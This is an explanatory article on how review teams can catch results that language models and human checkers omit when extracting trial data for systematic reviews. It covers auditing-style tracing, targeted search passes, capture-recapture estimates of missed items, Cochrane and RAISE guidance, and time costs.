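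It also helps to split "not reported" into several answers for the model to choose from, such as "the paper does not mention this", "the paper mentions this but gives no usable number" and "this may be in a file I was not given". The second would suit papers that give only a *p*-value, which accounted for many of the false "not specified" entries that Sercombe and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have tested whether the extra options reduce omissions.

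Some systems attach a confidence rating to each value so that people can concentrate on the doubtful ones. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), which describes one such system, values rated low or medium typically made up no more than 10% of the extracted data points but included most of the inaccurate ones. A result with no entry has no rating, however, so a team that checked only the flagged values would save a lot of time on finding wrong values but would not find missing outcomes.

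### Checking in both directions

Financial auditors have the same problem as data checkers. A company's ledger may record a sale that never took place or leave out a debt the company owes. To test whether recorded sales are real, which auditors call occurrence, they pick entries from the ledger and look for the invoice and shipping document behind each one. This procedure is called vouching. To test whether the ledger is complete, they use a procedure called tracing, in which they pick shipping documents and follow each one to its entry in the ledger.

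International Standard on Auditing 500, on audit evidence, states that the relevance of a test can depend on its direction. For example, examining the recorded debts to suppliers is a relevant test if the auditor suspects that the company has overstated them, but not if the auditor suspects that some are missing. To find missing debts, the standard suggests looking at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

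In this analogy, the extraction form is the ledger and the paper holds the documents. Checking each entry on the form against the paper is vouching, which cannot show that the form is complete, however careful the checker is. Tracing starts from the paper and checks that its data are on the form. The trial's registration is like a supplier's statement, an outside record that may include something missing from the books.

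Numbering helps people find missing items in both fields. Companies number their shipping documents so that a gap in the sequence reveals a lost one. Journals number supplementary tables, so a checker who has S1, S2 and S4 can tell, without reading them, that the team never downloaded S3.

The checker goes through the results section and each table, and marks every result with its place on the form or a reason for leaving it out, such as "not in protocol". Someone can then compare the written reason with the protocol, which gives a checker who wrongly dismisses a quality-of-life table a chance to notice the mistake.

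The comparison with auditing is weaker on sampling. An auditor usually traces a sample of documents, because a few unrecorded invoices rarely matter to a large company's accounts. But a single unrecorded table with seven cases of liver injury can decide a review's conclusion about harm, so the checker has to trace every result the review needs. No study of data extraction seems to have randomly assigned checkers to work in one direction or the other, so the case for tracing is based on its logic and its long use in auditing.

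### Separate passes for items that often go missing

After the general check, the checker goes back to the paper several times, looking for one kind of result each time. These passes cover the results that models and people tend to miss, or that would do the most damage if missed.

Counting rows is a quick way to check for missing subgroups. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted results from IPSOS, a lung cancer trial, for patients grouped by a tumour marker. The model left out two of the 12 subgroup rows and made at least one error in eight. A checker who counted 12 rows in the paper and ten on the form would have known at once that something was missing. The same model extracted every row correctly as part of a system that proposes values and then rereads the paper to correct them. This is weak evidence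 of how often single attempts fail, because it is one table that the system's developers chose to illustrate why they do.

Counting can mislead too, because a form with the right number of rows might omit one subgroup and include another that the paper never reported. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) avoids this by scoring extraction at three levels: whether the model identified that an article had a given type of data, how many entries it extracted, and whether their contents matched the human-extracted ones. A checker can follow the same sequence on each pass.

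Places to look for adverse events include the safety section, the diagram of participants who dropped out, and the trial registry. Investigators who post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, must list all serious adverse events, including rare ones that a paper may omit because they fall below its 5% reporting threshold.

Null results often appear only as a clause in running text. The checker can search the file for phrases such as "did not differ", "no significant" and "similar between groups". The checker can then compare the outcomes in the methods section with those in the results. The search takes a few minutes, but it fails on scanned pages and figures.

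The last pass covers the supplements. The checker opens and lists every file, including spreadsheets, and records whether the model received it and whether it contains anything the review needs. This pass would have found the migraine trial's adverse-event table even if all the others had missed it.

The recommendation to make several narrow passes has some support from radiology, where readers who find one abnormality are prone to miss a second, and from the finding that models extract less completely when a paper has many results. Nobody seems to have compared four short passes with one long reading that takes the same total time.

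### Estimating what both readers missed

A checker may miss some items no matter how many passes they make. A team can estimate how many by having a second person extract a sample of the studies without seeing the form. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

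Suppose that, in a sample of ten trials, the machine finds 50 of the items the review needs. A person working independently finds 45, including 40 that the machine also found.

Known items = 50 + 45 − 40 = 55

The person found 40 of the machine's 50 items, or 80%. If the person also found 80% of everything in the papers, the 45 items are 80% of the total:

Estimated total = 45 / 0.80 = 50 × 45 / 40 = 56

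Both readers missed about one item. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.3, so a rough 95% interval for the total runs from 55, the number already found, to 59.

The calculation assumes that an item the machine found is no easier for the person to find than one the machine missed. That is unlikely, because the person and the machine both find results in the main table more easily than results in footnotes. The next table shows ten trials that produce the counts above but contain 60 items, 20 of them hard to find.

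| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the papers | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Machine found | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person found | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Both found | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Neither found | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimate from the formula | 40 | 20 | 56 |

There were five items that neither reader found, five times as many as the formula gives, and the true total of 60 lies outside the interval. The person found 80% of the items the machine found, because most of those were easy, but only 75% of all 60.

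The formula gives the right answer for the easy and hard items separately, so a team can improve the estimate by making one calculation for main outcomes and another for subgroups and adverse events. Each calculation then uses fewer items, so a difference of one item can change the result considerably. With five shared hard items the estimate is 20, but with four it would be 25.

The true total can be far above the estimate, because no calculation can account for items that neither reader had any chance of finding. If the team overlooked a supplement with ten more results, both readers would miss all ten and the estimate would stay at 56.

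Invented items, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five of the ten items that only the machine found were not in the papers, the machine would have found only 45 real items, and the estimate would fall to 51 (45 × 45 / 40). The team should therefore check every unmatched item against the paper before using the formula. The estimate would also be too high if the machine were best at the items that people find hardest, such as facts scattered through long text.

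Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many studies a literature search missed, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. No published study seems to have tested it on data extraction.

The items that only the person found may be more useful to the team than the total. In the example, the person found five such items in ten trials, so the team should expect about 20 more if the review has 40 other trials. If four of the five are adverse events from supplements, the team can search the supplements of all 40 for adverse events. For this purpose, the person should compare the sample with the form after the checker has corrected it, because the remaining gaps are the ones that would reach the review.

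Kitchenham and colleagues suggest validating a tool on a random 5% to 20% of a review's items, with two people working independently and settling their differences, and running the prompt at least twice. A random sample can easily miss the papers that produce the most failures. In tests by Kravchuk and colleagues, one publication produced 28 of the 44 failures, and a 10% sample would have a one in ten chance of including it. A team could add a few of the longest and most crowded papers to the random sample, but it should leave their results out of the estimate for the whole review.

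### What current guidance requires

Cochrane's conduct standards for reviews are the most demanding. According to Gartlehner, they make dual independent extraction mandatory for outcome data and highly desirable for study characteristics. The second person works from the paper, so this amounts to a paper-to-form check, but both people can overlook the same item. The standards do not cover omissions separately.

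*Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the accompanying handbook, now in version 6.5, explains that clear reporting lets others replicate a review's methods. By that principle, a review should state whether its checkers searched the papers or only confirmed what was on the form.

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result, and they must declare any use of AI in data extraction and describe how they verified the output. The statement does not distinguish missing items from wrong ones, but it does address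 omissions at an earlier stage, when reviewers choose studies by reading abstracts. One person working alone wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies, and the statement suggests using AI as a second reader to reduce this risk.

The joint position builds on the RAISE recommendations (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), whose latest guidance on choosing and using tools dates from March 2026. Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that reviewers who use any tool based on a language model should either verify its output or validate the tool within their own review. In the categories that Cochrane has reproduced, verification typically means that a person reads the entire output and amends it where necessary. A checker could do this carefully and never look for an outcome missing from the output, so this definition covers vouching but not tracing. Validation is more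 likely to reveal omissions, because it requires a comparison with something other than the output.

Kitchenham and colleagues warn that a wrong, missing or spurious effect size can silently corrupt a meta-analysis, and they recommend that at least two people extract the data independently. They see no inherent difference between these errors and advise against weighting them differently when scoring a tool. For study selection, however, they do treat errors differently, because reviewers can remove a wrongly included study later but may never recover a missed one. The same reasoning seems to apply to data extraction, since a result that nobody extracted has no row on the forest plot for anyone to question.

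They also point out that when a study reports a number, the extracted value can be checked against the paper, so accuracy tests do not need two people's opinions as the standard. This works well for values on the form. But to count omissions, someone has to find every needed number in the paper, and one person may miss some.

Cochrane's ongoing test of AI tools in about 15 review updates separates missing items from wrong values most clearly. The researchers will drop a tool if its sensitivity for data extraction falls below 92% or if major errors exceed 3%, so a tool cannot pass by being accurate on a small share of the data. Sensitivity may still mix the two kinds of error, as it probably did in the six live reviews. If the researchers score items that way, the threshold is also hard to meet, because those reviews reached only 89.4% with Claude and a checker, and 86.5% with people alone.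 Flemyng acknowledges there is no agreement yet on what counts as good enough.

### Whether the time saved pays for the checking

The procedure takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use a machine. The next table gives a rough time budget for one trial, based on assumed times.

| Step | Assumption | Minutes per trial | Evidence in data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the expected items | Registration, methods section and titles | 10 | Not tested on people |
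| Check "not reported" entries | Four entries at three minutes each | 12 | Naming items raises models' recall |
| Trace results to the form | Results section and tables | 15 | None, borrowed from auditing |
| Make separate passes | Four passes at four minutes each | 16 | One illustration, for subgroups |
| Extract a sample independently | 210 minutes for one trial in ten | 21 | None, borrowed from ecology |
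| Total | | 74 | |

Whether there is time for this procedure depends on how much time the machine saved to begin with. Kharawala and colleagues recorded 70 minutes per paper with the model and 180 by hand, so adding 74 minutes would cut the saving from 110 minutes to 36. In the six live reviews, Claude saved about 41 minutes per study, so the same addition would make the AI-assisted method about 33 minutes slower. The actual slowdown would be somewhat smaller, because the checkers in those reviews were already supposed to look for missing items and part of the 74 minutes would replace work they had done.

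Dual independent extraction takes six hours per paper, at three hours per person, compared with about two hours and 25 minutes for the machine, the checker and the whole procedure. A team that would otherwise follow Cochrane's standard of dual extraction could therefore save a lot of time, but a team that would otherwise have one person extract and another verify might save none.

Time savings may also be smaller than developers expect. Clark and colleagues found little evidence up to January 2025 that generative AI saves time in evidence synthesis. Kitchenham and colleagues expect modest savings on extraction in most reviews, because there are few studies to extract data from and writing good prompts takes considerable effort. Eight hours spent preparing the prompts and protocol list would add 48 minutes per trial to a review of ten trials but about five minutes per trial to a review of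 100.

Large reviews have the strongest reason to use a machine. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), pairs of reviewers took about a year to extract data from 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19, even with software that flagged their disagreements. At 74 minutes per paper, the procedure would take one person about 660 hours, or 16 working weeks, for that many papers. A team doing a review this large would probably do the quick steps for every paper, such as naming the items and checking the numbering of supplements, but trace every result only for outcomes that enter a main analysis.

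### Extracting by hand first

Some reviewers have people extract the data first and then use a machine as the second reader. For their review of nine studies, *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, Alagna, Prox and Hanisch (2026) had two people extract everything independently before they consulted the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Alagna and colleagues chose this order to reduce the risk from hallucinated values, but it should also help with omissions. A person who has no form to look at has to search the paper, and anything the model adds afterwards is a specific value with a specific source. An item that the model omits is then missed only if the person missed it too.

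In the example with 60 items, a person working alone finds 45. If the machine then extracts the same trials and the person adds what it found, the form has 55. If the machine goes first and the person only checks its entries against the papers, the form has 50. If the machine went first and the person still extracted independently, the form would also have 55, so the gain comes from two separate searches of the paper. Putting the person first helps in practice because it removes the temptation to skip the search.

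The arrangement works less well if people give the model the finished human form and ask it to find mistakes. When Stewart-Evans and colleagues tried this, the model caught two of 39 planted errors. If the model instead extracts the data without seeing the human version, people get a list of differences to settle. They can still make commission errors at that stage by replacing a correct number with the model's wrong one.

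Extracting by hand first saves no extraction time and adds the work of settling differences. Kitchenham and colleagues describe a machine used this way as an additional research assistant that makes the review more reliable. A team could reduce this work by having people go first only on outcome data and adverse events, with the machine as second reader, and having the machine go first on descriptive fields such as country, setting and length of follow-up. Cochrane's standards make a similar distinction between outcome data and study characteristics.
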